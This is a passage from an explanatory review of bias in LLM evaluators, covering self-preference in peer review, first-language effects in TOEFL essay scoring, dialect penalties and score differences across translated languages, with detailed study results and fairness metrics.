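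The evidence on length is less settled. Ye and colleagues grouped 1,000 papers by length and found that longer ones more often received positive ratings. They did not lengthen any papers, so the longer ones may have been rated better because they contained more experiments. In *LLM-REVal*, shorter papers scored slightly higher, but this could be because the model-written papers were shorter and also scored higher.

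### Papers about risk and fairness

Li, Gu and colleagues noticed that the lower-scoring human papers were disproportionately about bias, risk, attacks on AI systems and other critical topics. When they counted negative keywords in the abstracts, they found that human papers with more of these words tended to score lower, while model-written papers with more of them tended to score higher. The model-written abstracts kept a positive tone however many negative words they contained, so the researchers concluded that the reviewing program gives lower scores to papers that treat critical topics negatively.

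The researchers isolated this explanation less well than the one about style, because they did not change the tone of any paper and score it again. Their keywords include "bias" and "injustice", but also "gap", "drop" and "sparsity", which appear in machine-learning papers on almost any topic. Papers about problems may also differ from other papers in what they contribute. When the simulated reviewers rejected the paper on fair predictions, they complained that it confirmed known biases and offered no new methods. Human reviewers often raise the same objection to papers that diagnose a problem without solving it.

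The researchers also point out that ICLR's real reviewers had given the repeatedly rejected papers about 5 out of 10, and that the conference had accepted one of them. But the program's scores correlate only moderately with human scores, so papers at the bottom of its ranking would tend to be nearer the middle of a human ranking even if it had no bias against their subject.

The evidence about tone is stronger. When Li, Wang and colleagues made claims of novelty more cautious, scores fell by 0.35 points, and when they narrowed claims about scope, scores fell by 0.29. The low scores that Thelwall, Jiang and Bath found for patient studies with negative results are consistent with this. Neither finding shows a penalty for the topic of risk or fairness itself. A direct test would be to write each abstract on these topics in both a neutral and an optimistic tone, do the same for other topics,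 and compare the scores.

Whether the penalty is for tone or for topic matters a great deal to fields such as AI safety, algorithmic fairness and toxicology. If it is for tone, researchers can avoid it only by making bad news sound better. A team that finds a skin-cancer detector failing on dark skin, for example, would have an incentive to open with a proposed fix. If it is for topic, rewriting would not help, and the affected fields, including the study of bias in LLM evaluators, could lose many acceptances even if the penalty were small.

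Admitting a paper's weaknesses may also be risky. Ye and colleagues examined 500 papers that stated their limitations and found that model reviews overlapped with those statements 4.5 times as much as human reviews did. An author who admits a weakness may therefore be supplying the model reviewer's criticism. The study compared comments, not scores, so it does not show whether admitting weaknesses lowers a paper's score.

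### Their own writing, or any model's?

In *LLM-REVal*, both DeepSeek reviewers and models from other companies favoured papers written by DeepSeek models, which suggests that the reviewers were not just favouring their own kind of text. On the three topics where the researchers tried other reviewers, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored the model-written papers higher than the human-written ones by 0.18 and 0.35 points, compared with 0.26 for DeepSeek-R1. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed the data from *AI-AI Bias* and also found a general preference for model-written text, with no detectable extra preference for a model's own.

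The rewriting experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues allows a similar check with newer models. In one condition, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 strengthened all six features at once. As a reviewer under the standard prompt, GPT-5.5 raised its scores by 0.09 points for Opus's versions and not at all for its own. All five reviewers scored Opus's versions higher than GPT-5.5's, and Claude Sonnet 5, from the same company as Opus, did not favor them by the largest margin. Baumann and colleagues found that rewriting raised the scores of GPT reviewers more than those of a Claude reviewer, and they linked this to self-preference. But only GPT models did the rewriting, so GPT reviewers may respond more strongly to rewrites by any model.

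Outside peer review, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found that models clearly preferred their own answers. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models ranked it, and all eight models showed this preference.

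Because the answer is the same in each comparison, its quality cannot explain the gap, but shared mistakes might. A model that is wrong about a dose will give the wrong dose and then judge that answer correct, but it would also approve the same error from another model. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested a related explanation, that a judge which gets a question wrong is also bad at judging answers to it. When a model's own answer was the worse of two, they replaced it with an equally poor answer from another model. The judges often preferred the replacement too. On average, this accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured in earlier experiments, though some models, mostly older and smaller than those in the medical test, still favoured their own answers.

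Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided differences in writing style by having models judge selections instead of generated text. Self-preference disappeared when the models were not told who had made each selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. But in the medical test, revealing the models' names slightly weakened self-preference. Familiar wording may explain part of self-preference, but *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that it persisted on coding tasks even among the outputs most predictable to the judge.

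### Model-assisted papers at real conferences

At real conferences, authors and reviewers both use models. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR and two other machine-learning conferences. It used word frequencies to estimate which texts were more than 15% model-written. The table gives average ratings at ICLR in 2024 and 2025.

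| | Review without model help | Review with model help | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper without model help | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| Paper with model help | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

Model-assisted reviews gave both kinds of paper higher scores, but they seemed to favour model-assisted papers by an extra 0.38 points. When Sharma and colleagues compared different reviews of the same paper, this difference shrank to 0.10 points and was not significant. They attribute it to general leniency towards weak papers, since model-assisted papers are more often weak. Reviews written entirely by GPT-4o also seemed to favour model-assisted papers, by 0.63 points across ICLR 2025 submissions, but not among the accepted ones.

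Leniency towards weak papers cannot fully explain the results in *LLM-REVal*, because it can narrow the gap between good and bad papers without putting the bad ones ahead. If the model-written papers were worse, as the judges of the 15 pairs tended to think, something else about them must have raised their scores, perhaps their confident presentation or their invented results.

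## Essays by non-native writers

If LLM evaluators give higher scores to confident, polished prose, people writing in a second language may lose marks for how they write. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) looked for such a penalty in 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test that many universities use in admissions. The essays date from 2006 and 2007 and come from TOEFL11, a public collection with 1,100 essays from speakers of each of 11 first languages.

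### How the model graded the TOEFL essays

Each essay answers one of eight questions, such as whether young people enjoy life more than older people do. At least two trained raters from ETS, which runs the test, scored every essay from 1 to 5. The public collection replaces these scores with three bands: low (1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) and high (4 to 5).

The LLM evaluator was Gemma 3 27B, one of the two models that scored the life-science articles. Gayed had trained it further on 480 other TOEFL essays and their human scores. Those essays answered two questions that were not among the eight used in the test. The model received the official scoring guide, the question and the essay, and returned a score in half points, which Gayed converted into a band.

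The model's band matched the human one for 77.8% of the essays and was two bands away for only two of them. Agreement ranged from 76.8% to 80.5% across the eight questions. The model tended toward the medium band, giving it to 42% of the essays that humans rated low and 27% of those they rated high.

To compare languages, Gayed measured how many standard deviations the model scored each essay above or below the average for its human band. The table gives the average for each language, ordered by how often the human raters gave a high band.

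| First language | Rated high by humans | Model's offset within bands | High essays the model moved down |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 61.2% | +0.55 | 14.4% |
| Hindi | 58.4% | +0.29 | 20.2% |
| French | 41.8% | +0.32 | 20.7% |
| Spanish | 41.6% | +0.11 | 24.9% |
| Turkish | 35.8% | −0.01 | 25.6% |
| Telugu | 31.5% | −0.10 | 31.4% |
| Italian | 28.5% | −0.01 | 29.4% |
| Chinese | 25.0% | −0.23 | 42.5% |
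| Korean | 23.0% | −0.34 | 42.3% |
| Arabic | 18.1% | −0.24 | 40.7% |
| Japanese | 17.1% | −0.34 | 48.4% |

In every band, speakers of the four European languages scored higher on average than speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The gap was 0.33 points for medium essays, 0.30 for high essays and 0.21 for low ones. An essay that human raters put in the high band had almost an even chance of dropping to medium if its writer was a Japanese speaker, and about a one in seven chance if the writer was a German speaker.

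The model scored essays by Korean and Chinese speakers low for their band and essays by Spanish speakers high. The number of training essays from each group does not explain this pattern. Of the 480 training essays, Korean speakers wrote 56 and Spanish speakers wrote 52, while Chinese speakers wrote more than any other group.

### Real differences in English

People with different first languages may differ in how well they write English. Schools in some countries teach it earlier, German is more closely related to English than Japanese is, and TOEFL candidates are not a random sample of any population. A lower average score for one group is therefore not by itself evidence of bias.

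Comparing essays within a band removes much but not all of this difference. The medium band covers scores from 2.5 to 3.5, and a strong group will probably have more of its medium essays near the top of that range. Gayed acknowledges that the offset could reflect either this uneven spread or a bias, and that the public data are not enough to tell which.

The table gives some support to the explanation that the offsets reflect real differences in English rather than bias. The groups that human raters scored highest are almost exactly those with the highest offsets, and the correlation between the two columns is 0.94. Such differences would produce this pattern if they persist within each band.

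A rough calculation suggests that they explain only part of the gap. If each region's true scores follow a bell curve that matches its shares of low, medium and high essays, the European group's medium essays would average about 0.1 points above the East Asian group's, compared with the 0.33 that Gayed observed. Errors by the human raters could raise the expected gap to perhaps 0.2, because a strong group's medium essays include more that deserved a high band but were scored too low. On these assumptions, at least a third of the gap remains unexplained. The individual human scores, which ETS has not published, would allow a proper test.

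### The standardised mean difference

Testing organisations usually check for group bias by comparing a model's scores for a group with human scores for the same group. The standardised mean difference expresses the gap in standard deviations:

standardised mean difference = (model's average for the group − human average for the group) ÷ standard deviation of all the human scores

*Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) reports scores from a task in which pupils described a picture for up to 2 points. Human scores averaged 1.43 with a standard deviation of 0.63, and automated scores averaged 1.42. For all pupils together, the standardised mean difference is −0.01 ÷ 0.63, or about −0.02.

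Suppose that one language group averages 1.30 from the human raters and 1.21 from the program. Its standardised mean difference is −0.09 ÷ 0.63, or −0.14. The group's human average is 0.13 points below the overall average, but the formula does not include this gap. The measure therefore treats the gap as real, which is right only if the human raters were fair.

The usual limits are 0.10 or 0.15 in either direction. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) traces them to a 2012 paper by Williamson, Xi and Breyer. They are rules of thumb, and ETS stresses that no single threshold suits every test. In one ETS case study, a writing task had a difference of 0.12 for one group and another task had a difference of 0.145. The testing programme kept the first task because the group was small and a review found no problem with the task. It stopped using the second task for reported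 scores because the group was large, the wording might have caused problems and many people's results would have changed.

An average can also hide errors that cancel out. Gayed's model moved about 84 essays by Japanese speakers up from the low band and about 91 down from the high band. If the bands are numbered 1 to 3, the standardised mean difference for Japanese speakers must lie between −0.09 and +0.07, however the model misplaced medium essays. For German speakers it is at most +0.09. Both groups would probably pass a limit of 0.10, although the model moved down 48% of the high-band essays by Japanese speakers and only 14% of those by German speakers. A university that admits only people in the high band would rely on the scores where the two groups differ most.

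Liu, Qi and Lu (2025) had already found a bias above the limits in *Enhancing GPT-based automated essay scoring*. According to Gayed, they trained GPT-3.5 on 2,640 essays from the same TOEFL collection and tested it on 880 others, 220 each by speakers of Chinese, French, German and Spanish. The model was more lenient than the human raters towards all four groups, and most lenient towards German speakers, with a standardised mean difference of +0.29, almost twice the looser limit.

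Only the extra leniency towards German speakers could be bias. Bunching cannot explain it, because German speakers were the strongest of the four groups and bunching lowers the scores of strong groups. However, the test set contained only four low-band essays by German speakers, and the model moved all four up.

Gayed points out that two separately trained models both gave German speakers higher scores than human raters did, which suggests that the cause lies in the essays rather than in one model. Errors in the human scores could also explain this agreement, since both studies used the same collection. If the ETS raters of 2006 and 2007 scored German speakers slightly too low, any accurate model would appear to score them too high.

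### The same content in non-native wording

A counterfactual swap changes the wording of a text but keeps its content, so the auditor doesn't have to settle who writes better English. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 60 good answers, 20 each for mathematics, programming and essay questions. They rewrote each one with grammatical errors, in informal language and in non-native phrasing, such as "We subtract 5 from both the sides: 2x is becoming 8." They told two open models from 2024, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, to score the content from 1 to 10 and ignore grammar, style and non-standard English.

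Both models still lowered essay scores for non-native phrasing (by 1.35 points with Llama and 0.90 with Qwen), informal language (1.90 and 1.20) and grammatical errors (0.60 and 0.30). In mathematics and programming, the only significant penalty was Qwen's 0.40 points for non-native phrasing in mathematics.

The instructions ruled out marks for language, so these penalties are bias if the content stayed the same. That is easier to guarantee for an equation than for an argument, which a clumsy rewrite can weaken. The researchers invented the non-native phrasing, so it may be cruder than what real students write. The small effect in mathematics is partly a ceiling effect, because both models gave nearly full marks to most of those answers.

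Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara (2026), in *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese*, used Japanese emails written by learners who spoke English, Chinese, French, Korean or Spanish. The emails asked for a recommendation letter, asked for a deadline extension or declined a request, and native speakers had then rewritten them. Each of 1,536 native raters read one email and rated its writer from 1 to 5 on nine qualities. Six models rated 145 pairs of emails in the same way.

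The nine qualities form three dimensions: fluency (whether the writer seems fluent, clear and precise), status (intelligent, competent and educated) and solidarity (approachable, trustworthy and considerate).

Native raters scored the learners' emails 1.11 points lower for fluency, 0.57 lower for status and 0.49 lower for solidarity. All six models also rated the learners' emails lower on all three dimensions. GPT-5.4 scored them 0.95 points lower for fluency and 0.62 lower for status, but only about 0.22 lower for solidarity. The other models were GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Japanese model PLaMo Prime 2.1 and two small open models, whose scores showed the smallest gaps.

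It is reasonable to rate a learner as less fluent, but much harder to justify rating them as less intelligent because of how they write in a foreign language. Competence rarely appeared in the models' explanations of their ratings, so a person checking the explanations might not notice the status penalty. The native versions may have been politer or better organised as well as more fluent, which would account for some of the gap.

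This experiment also shows a problem with using human scores as the standard. The models' gaps were mostly smaller than the native raters', so an auditor who treated those ratings as correct would conclude that most of the models were fair or even generous to learners. But both the models and the people judged a writer's intelligence from surface features of the text.

The models also rated learners with different first languages differently in 17 of 18 tests, while the differences among the native raters' scores were not significant. The researchers suggest that models track textual details more finely than people do. However, each email had only four or five human raters, which made the human data noisier, so people may make similar distinctions that the experiment could not detect.

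### Why removing names does not help

The models had no information about who wrote the TOEFL essays or the Japanese emails. The lower ratings came from the text alone, so deleting names would have changed nothing. Double-blind review hides a name such as "Gondar" or "Chen", but an evaluator can still mark an author down for a missing article or an unusual preposition.

Non-native writing can also reveal the writer's identity. ETS designed the TOEFL11 collection partly for research on identifying a writer's first language from English text, and *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) cites evidence that LLMs can infer students' identities from their essays. An evaluator could therefore stereotype a writer even when no one has named the writer's group.

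Writers can remove some of these cues by having a model edit their text, and Orita and colleagues note that learners increasingly do so. Because model evaluators prefer model-written prose, this may give writers an advantage as well as remove a penalty. But people who cannot afford good tools, or whose school forbids them, would then compete against edited text. Such editing would also defeat the purpose of a language exam.

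### Race and dialect in essay grading

*Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* (Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent test of score differences by race. It had GPT-4o score about 5,200 argumentative essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12 on a scale from 1 to 6. Asian and Pacific Islander pupils scored 0.71 standard deviations above Black pupils. Pupils still learning English scored 0.34 standard deviations below the rest, and poorer pupils scored 0.38 below better-off ones.

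These are raw gaps between groups, and the human raters' scores showed similar gaps. When the researchers compared GPT-4o's average for each group with the human average, they found only "small or negligible" differences and concluded that bias was minimal. But they counted a difference as practically important only if it was at least 0.5 standard deviations, more than three times the looser limit used in the testing industry. ETS would have cause to investigate a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which the researchers would call small.

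GPT-4o also kept its scores in a narrow range and never gave a 6. If one group writes more of the best essays, a narrow range shrinks that group's lead, which can look like fairness. But it also lowers the score of every excellent essay, including those by pupils from groups with low averages. Burleigh and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the scores that different groups receive for essays of equal quality.

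*Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning* (Fan and Yun, 2026) compared native and second-language writers in this way. Among essays that humans scored above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, one small language model trained on marked essays scored second-language writers 0.10 lower than native writers, and another scored them 0.20 lower. This fits the TOEFL results, in which strong writers who spoke Japanese or Korean also lost points. However, the study pooled two essay collections whose human scores were assigned separately, so equal scores may not mean equal quality.

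General-purpose LLMs may still be an improvement on older graders. *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) found that a conventional machine-learning program usually had larger disparities by race and family income than GPT-4o mini. *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (Huang and Wilson, 2025) similarly found larger overall gaps for English learners with a traditional grader and subtler ones with LLMs.

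Another way to test for racial bias is to attribute the same essay to different pupils. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) summarises an experiment by Warr in which ChatGPT 3.5 scored identical writing differently when the prompt changed the pupil's race, family income or type of school. Few teachers would put a pupil's race in a prompt, but some might mention the school.

The best evidence on dialect bias comes from tasks other than grading. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models, which score possible answers during post-training and so shape an LLM's preferences. These models agreed with human preferences about 4% less often on texts in African American Language than on texts in mainstream English, and they often scored the mainstream version higher. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) gave ten open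 models statements with matched meanings in different dialects and asked for judgments related to housing. All ten penalised African American English and Nigerian Pidgin. A model with such associations might carry them into essay scores. Jadhav and colleagues found penalties for informal wording, which makes this more plausible, although slang is not the same as dialect.

### When language is a fair criterion

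Test designers ask whether scores vary for reasons unrelated to the skill they want to measure. ETS calls such variation construct-irrelevant variance. The TOEFL measures English, so deducting points for weak English is unfair only if two essays in equally good English receive different scores because their errors or structure are typical of different first languages. On a history exam, most of the points deducted for weak English would be unrelated to the skill being measured.

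How much each error should matter is disputed even within language tests. *Divergent Preferences Between Human Raters and Large Language Models* compared scores from the Chinese model Qwen with human scores for 505 English essays by Chinese high-school students. The overall scores were highly consistent, but Qwen gave more weight to grammar and sophisticated vocabulary, especially in the best essays, while human raters tolerated minor errors and emphasised content. Both approaches measure English, but Qwen's would more heavily penalise a student who argues well but makes small mistakes.

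People also disagree about whose English counts as correct. A grader that treats standard American usage as the goal will mark down a Nigerian writer for forms that are normal in Nigeria. This is easier to defend in a test for admission to an American university than in a test of whether someone communicates well in English.

A research paper is a harder case, because its readers need the language to understand the science. One defence of marking down poor prose is that an unclear paper wastes readers' time and makes mistakes harder to find. The objection is that poor prose, unlike a bad experiment, is something a copy-editor can fix in a day or two without knowing the field, so rejecting a paper for its language would discard sound research unnecessarily.

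A reviewer might separate language errors that change a paper's meaning from those that don't. Suppose a paper says "The samples was heated at 80 °C for two hours." Another laboratory could follow that sentence exactly despite the grammatical error, so the error should at most affect a mark for presentation. Now suppose the paper says "The drug reduced the risk to 20%." If the authors mean that the risk fell by 20%, this grammatical sentence misstates the finding, and a reviewer has good reason to hold it against the paper until they correct it.

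The REF's criteria of originality, significance and rigour do not include good English, so an LLM evaluator using them should lower a paper's score only where the language leaves the work in doubt. A reviewer who gives separate marks can follow this rule, but a single overall score hides the reason for any deduction. An auditor could check for a language penalty by correcting only the grammar in a set of papers and scoring them again. If the marks for rigour rose on papers whose methods were already clear, the original marks included a penalty for the English.

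## The same text in different languages, and the training-data explanation

When essays by different people get different scores, the gap may reflect better English rather than bias. Comparing translations avoids this problem, because a professional translation keeps the content of a text while changing nearly every word. It also tests the hypothesis that evaluators favour whatever is common in their training data. Most of that data is in English, so if the hypothesis is right, the English version of an answer should score higher than the Hindi one. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) found roughly the opposite.

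### Twenty-three versions of the same answers

The researchers took about 400 answers to chatbot instructions from a public test set that exists in English and in professional translations into 22 other languages. Eight evaluators scored every version. Four were LLMs prompted to give a score from 1 to 5. The other four were post-training reward models, which have no fixed scale, so the last column of the table shows how many standard deviations a language scored above or below each reward model's own average.

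| Language | Prompted LLMs (1 to 5) | Reward models (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.71 | +0.22 |
| Greek | 3.51 | +0.54 |
| Persian | 3.50 | +0.17 |
| Japanese | 3.46 | −0.14 |
| Hebrew | 3.44 | +0.29 |
| Chinese | 3.33 | −0.38 |
| English | 3.25 | −0.54 |
| Spanish | 3.24 | −0.27 |
| French | 3.23 | −0.30 |
| Italian | 3.20 | −0.07 |

The prompted LLMs scored the same answers half a point higher in Hindi than in Italian. Hindi is something of an outlier, and without it the range shrinks to 0.31 points. The reward models scored English lowest. Two newer judges, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3-32B, had gaps of 0.55 to 1.28 points between their highest and lowest languages, and English was among the bottom three languages in every test.

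The less web text a language has, the higher its reward-model scores tend to be (a rank correlation of −0.81). The link is weaker for the prompted LLMs, and Japanese is an exception, since it has more web text than Italian but scored higher. The paper's appendix classes Hindi, Persian and Arabic as high-resource and none of the 23 languages as low-resource, so the results may not extend to low-resource languages such as Yoruba.

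For the prompted LLMs, the researchers translated the scoring instructions as well as the answers, so part of the half-point gap may come from how a model interprets "fair judge" or "quality score" in Hindi. The reward models received no instructions, so translated instructions cannot explain their results.

English was also the only version that was not a translation, which might have lowered its scores somewhat, because judges tend to favour translated text. In *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o choose between human-written passages and machine-translated versions of them in 30 languages. It tended to favour the machine translations, especially in languages with little training text. But the French, Spanish and Italian versions also scored low, and they were translations.

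### Generosity or missed mistakes

Each item in the test set has a better and a worse answer, and Zhou, Resck and colleagues scored only the worse ones. They did this to avoid too many top scores, but it makes the result harder to interpret. A judge that is worse at Hindi than English will miss more faults in a Hindi answer and so score it higher. That would still be bias as defined earlier, because the faults are the same in both languages, but it would help only weak work, and a researcher with an excellent paper in Hindi would not benefit.

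Some of the paper's figures support this explanation. One reward model, Skywork-LLaMA, identified the better of two chat answers 99% of the time in English, 83% in Hindi and 74% in Hebrew. Another model's accuracy fell from 97% in English to 56% in Hebrew, little better than guessing. This kind of accuracy therefore varied across languages for these two models, although the researchers describe it as stable.

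Missed faults probably don't explain the whole difference between languages. On safety questions, Skywork-LLaMA was nearly as accurate in Ukrainian as in English (87% and 93%), yet 67% of the Ukrainian answers passed a cut-off used for all languages, compared with only 23% of the English ones. A gap that large suggests that the model gives Ukrainian answers higher scores regardless of quality. Scoring the better answers too would settle this, because a general preference for Ukrainian should raise the scores of both good and bad answers, while missed faults should raise only those of bad ones.

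### Choosing between two languages

In pairwise judging, the evaluator sees two texts and chooses the better one. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested pairwise judging in *Fairness or Fluency?* with 11,478 exam questions in English and 14 other languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba. Seven LLMs, among them GPT-5.1, chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, with instructions not to consider the language.

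When both answers were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. They did better in Italian than in Japanese or Chinese, which have more web text, so similarity to English may matter more than the amount of text available. The accuracy gap between English and other languages was smallest in mathematics and engineering and largest in subjects such as psychology, business and economics. These differences in accuracy do not necessarily mean that the judges favour anyone.

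The mixed-language test measures preference more directly. The judge chose between an English answer and one in another language, either of which could be the correct one. Suppose a judge is right 85% of the time when the correct answer is in English and 70% when it is in Swahili. The questions are the same, so the 15-point difference measures its preference for English.

When the question was in English, most judges favoured English answers. When it was in the other language, the judges differed. Aya Expanse, a model built for multilingual use, still almost always favoured English, while M-Prometheus, a model trained to judge text in many languages, almost always favoured the other language. Prometheus 2, an earlier judge model, favoured English over some languages but not others. An institution that tested its evaluator only with English questions could therefore be wrong about which language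 it favours when questions are in another language.

The prompt also allowed no ties, and a forced choice can make a very slight leaning look like a firm preference. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) allowed ties. Four models compared good English answers with their Chinese translations and called a tie in 82% to 97.5% of cases. When they did choose, they picked the Chinese version more often. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, chose Chinese in 15.0% of comparisons and English in 2.6%.

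Language still affected the models' judgments in Yin's experiment. When Yin translated both answers in a pair into Chinese, or into a mixture of Chinese and English, 10.7% to 14.4% of the verdicts changed. All four models were most accurate in English.

### Do the two studies conflict?

Scoring texts one at a time (pointwise judging) can reveal a fault that comparing pairs in the same language misses. Suppose a judge gives a good English proposal 4.0 and a bad one 2.5, but gives their Hindi translations 4.5 and 3.0. The good proposal ranks first in both languages, so a same-language pairwise test doesn't detect the higher Hindi scores. But if a funder accepts everything above 2.8, the bad proposal is rejected in English and accepted in Hindi.

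This explains how a judge can rank answers well within each language and still be unfair across languages, but not the mixed-language results. A judge that gives Hindi an extra half point should favour Hindi when it compares a Hindi answer with an English one, but most judges in *Fairness or Fluency?* favoured the English answer when the question was in English.

Both studies tested M-Prometheus and Aya Expanse, which allows a rough comparison. M-Prometheus scored Hindi answers 0.26 points above English ones on average, which fits its preference for non-English answers when the question is in the same language. Aya Expanse scored Hindi answers 0.48 points above English ones but nearly always favoured English in direct comparisons, so the direction of its bias seems to depend on whether it is scoring answers or choosing between them.

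However, the two studies also used different material. One used flawed chatbot answers and the other used short exam answers, half of them correct. Zhou, Luo and colleagues report that judges in earlier pointwise studies gave *lower* scores to languages with little training text, so the disagreement isn't only between pointwise and pairwise judging. One of those studies, *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), emphasises inconsistency and found judgments least reliable in low-resource languages. A judge that cannot tell good from bad in a language will tend to overrate bad answers and underrate good ones, so the direction of the bias may depend on which answers the researchers chose. Nobody seems to have had the same judges both score and compare the same good and bad answers, which would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

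For now, a funder that accepts proposals in several languages should not assume that a score of 3.5 means the same in each. Subtracting each language's average surplus partly solves the problem. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, it cut the largest gap in acceptance rates between languages from 33.4 to 11.6 percentage points on average. Like dividing scores by a field's average, it would also remove real differences in quality.

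### Does perplexity explain it?

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. Compare "We boiled the water" with "We boiled the violin". Suppose a model gives "We" a probability of 1/20 as the first word, "boiled" 1/50 as the next, then "the" 1/2 and "water" 1/5. Multiplied together, these make 1/10,000. The sentence has four words, so its perplexity is the fourth root of 10,000, which is 10. On average, the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely words. If "violin" has a probability of 1/50,000, the product is 1/100,000,000 and the perplexity is 100. The general formula is:

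perplexity = exp(−average log probability per word)

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A text with low perplexity is predictable to the model, but it isn't necessarily true or good. For example, a familiar myth can be more predictable than a new discovery.

Judges might favour English because English text is more predictable to them. Zhou, Luo and colleagues found that judges tended to choose the answer with the lower perplexity, but the correlations were only about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation in how strongly a judge preferred one answer. Taking the answer's language into account improved the prediction further, especially for Yoruba.

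Their measure of perplexity is noisy, though. An answer may have high perplexity for a judge only because of its phrasing, so they had GPT-4.1 rewrite each answer in the judge's style before measuring perplexity. As they acknowledge, errors in this rewriting would make perplexity look less important than it is and language look more important.

Zhou, Resck and colleagues found the reverse pattern. The models gave the highest scores in the languages where they assigned the answers the lowest probability, and the researchers suggest that models score more leniently when they are uncertain. For each answer, they added up the negative log probabilities of all the tokens, without averaging. One Llama model had a total of 9,441 in Hebrew and 3,603 in English, largely because it splits Hebrew into more tokens. The averages per token were almost identical (33.97 and 33.52), so perplexity, which uses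 the average, would hardly distinguish the two languages.

Those averages also look wrong. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a model that guessed at random would average about 11.8. The reported averages are three times worse than that, but a trained model should do far better than chance. There is also evidence for the link with uncertainty that does not depend on these figures. When the researchers had two prompted LLMs judge each answer five times, the languages with more disagreement between the five judgments also tended to get higher scores.

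### Names and places

Neither language study supports the simple rule that models give higher scores to text that resembles more of their training data. Training could still bias scores in several ways, and the evidence differs for each. A model might associate certain names and places with good work, have too little training data on a field to judge it, score predictable text higher, or acquire biases in post-training.

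For names and places, two studies examined the training text. *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation* (2023) found that the GPT-NeoX models mentioned countries at rates that closely matched how often the countries appeared in their training data. *Language-Agnostic Bias Detection in Language Models with Bias Probing* (2023) found that BERT, an early language model, tended to have more positive associations with nationalities that appeared in more positive contexts in its training text. Both results are correlations, and neither study examined how models score people's work.

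Counterfactual swaps provide the direct evidence that such details change scores. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, separated prestige from country and found an effect of 0.185 points for a prestigious university and 0.126 for a developed country, with average scores around 7.5. But neither swaps nor the CVs that a model invented for *Prestige over merit* can show where the association came from.

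In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) asked 36 models about thousands of people, projects and other named things. They counted a name as recognised only if the model gave a specific fact that was not in the question. Models recognised researchers at the most prominent institutions more often than others with similar citation counts. Li and Shi attribute this to the amount of text about those institutions, but they inferred that amount instead of counting it, and a model that recognises a researcher may not score them higher. *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* (2025) raises the possibility that ChatGPT scored some university departments highly because of positive associations from its training data.

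### Thin knowledge of a field

No study appears to have compared the amount of text from each research field in a model's training data with the scores the model gives that field. Zhou, Resck and colleagues made a similar comparison for languages, but they used each language's share of public web pages in place of its share of the training data.

Even deciding which fields are well represented is difficult, because a field that is scarce in papers may be common in books. *Data Darwinism Part I* (2026) gives the make-up of one large scientific training corpus. Medicine accounts for 38.87% of the text from papers, and the humanities and social sciences for 6.93%. Among books, the humanities and social sciences account for 59.02% and medicine for 11.05%. Across both sources, medicine makes up about 31% of the text, the humanities and social sciences 21%, and computer science and physics 7% each.

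The closest evidence is about models' knowledge and accuracy. *ScienceMeter* (2025) counted terms from ten fields in a public training corpus and tested how well models kept and updated their scientific knowledge. The amount of text about a field made little difference. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) tested how well models judge papers in different disciplines. For Qwen 3.8 Max, the correlation with the benchmark's standard was 0.78 in physics and 0.31 in medicine. The paper suggests that the training data covers physics better, but it did not measure that coverage. If the model's training data resembled the corpus in *ScienceMeter*, it would contain more than four times as much text about medicine as about physics, and the explanation would fail. Another model, Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro, did worse in physics than in any other discipline.

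Limited knowledge of a field would mainly make a judge less accurate, and its scores could be too high or too low. The life-science results also don't fit a simple rule that less training text leads to lower scores, since research on patients scored low although medical text is plentiful. A proper test would be to train two copies of a model on the same data, except with most of the chemistry papers removed for one, and have both score the same chemistry papers. This would be expensive with a large model but feasible with a small one.

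### A preference for predictable text

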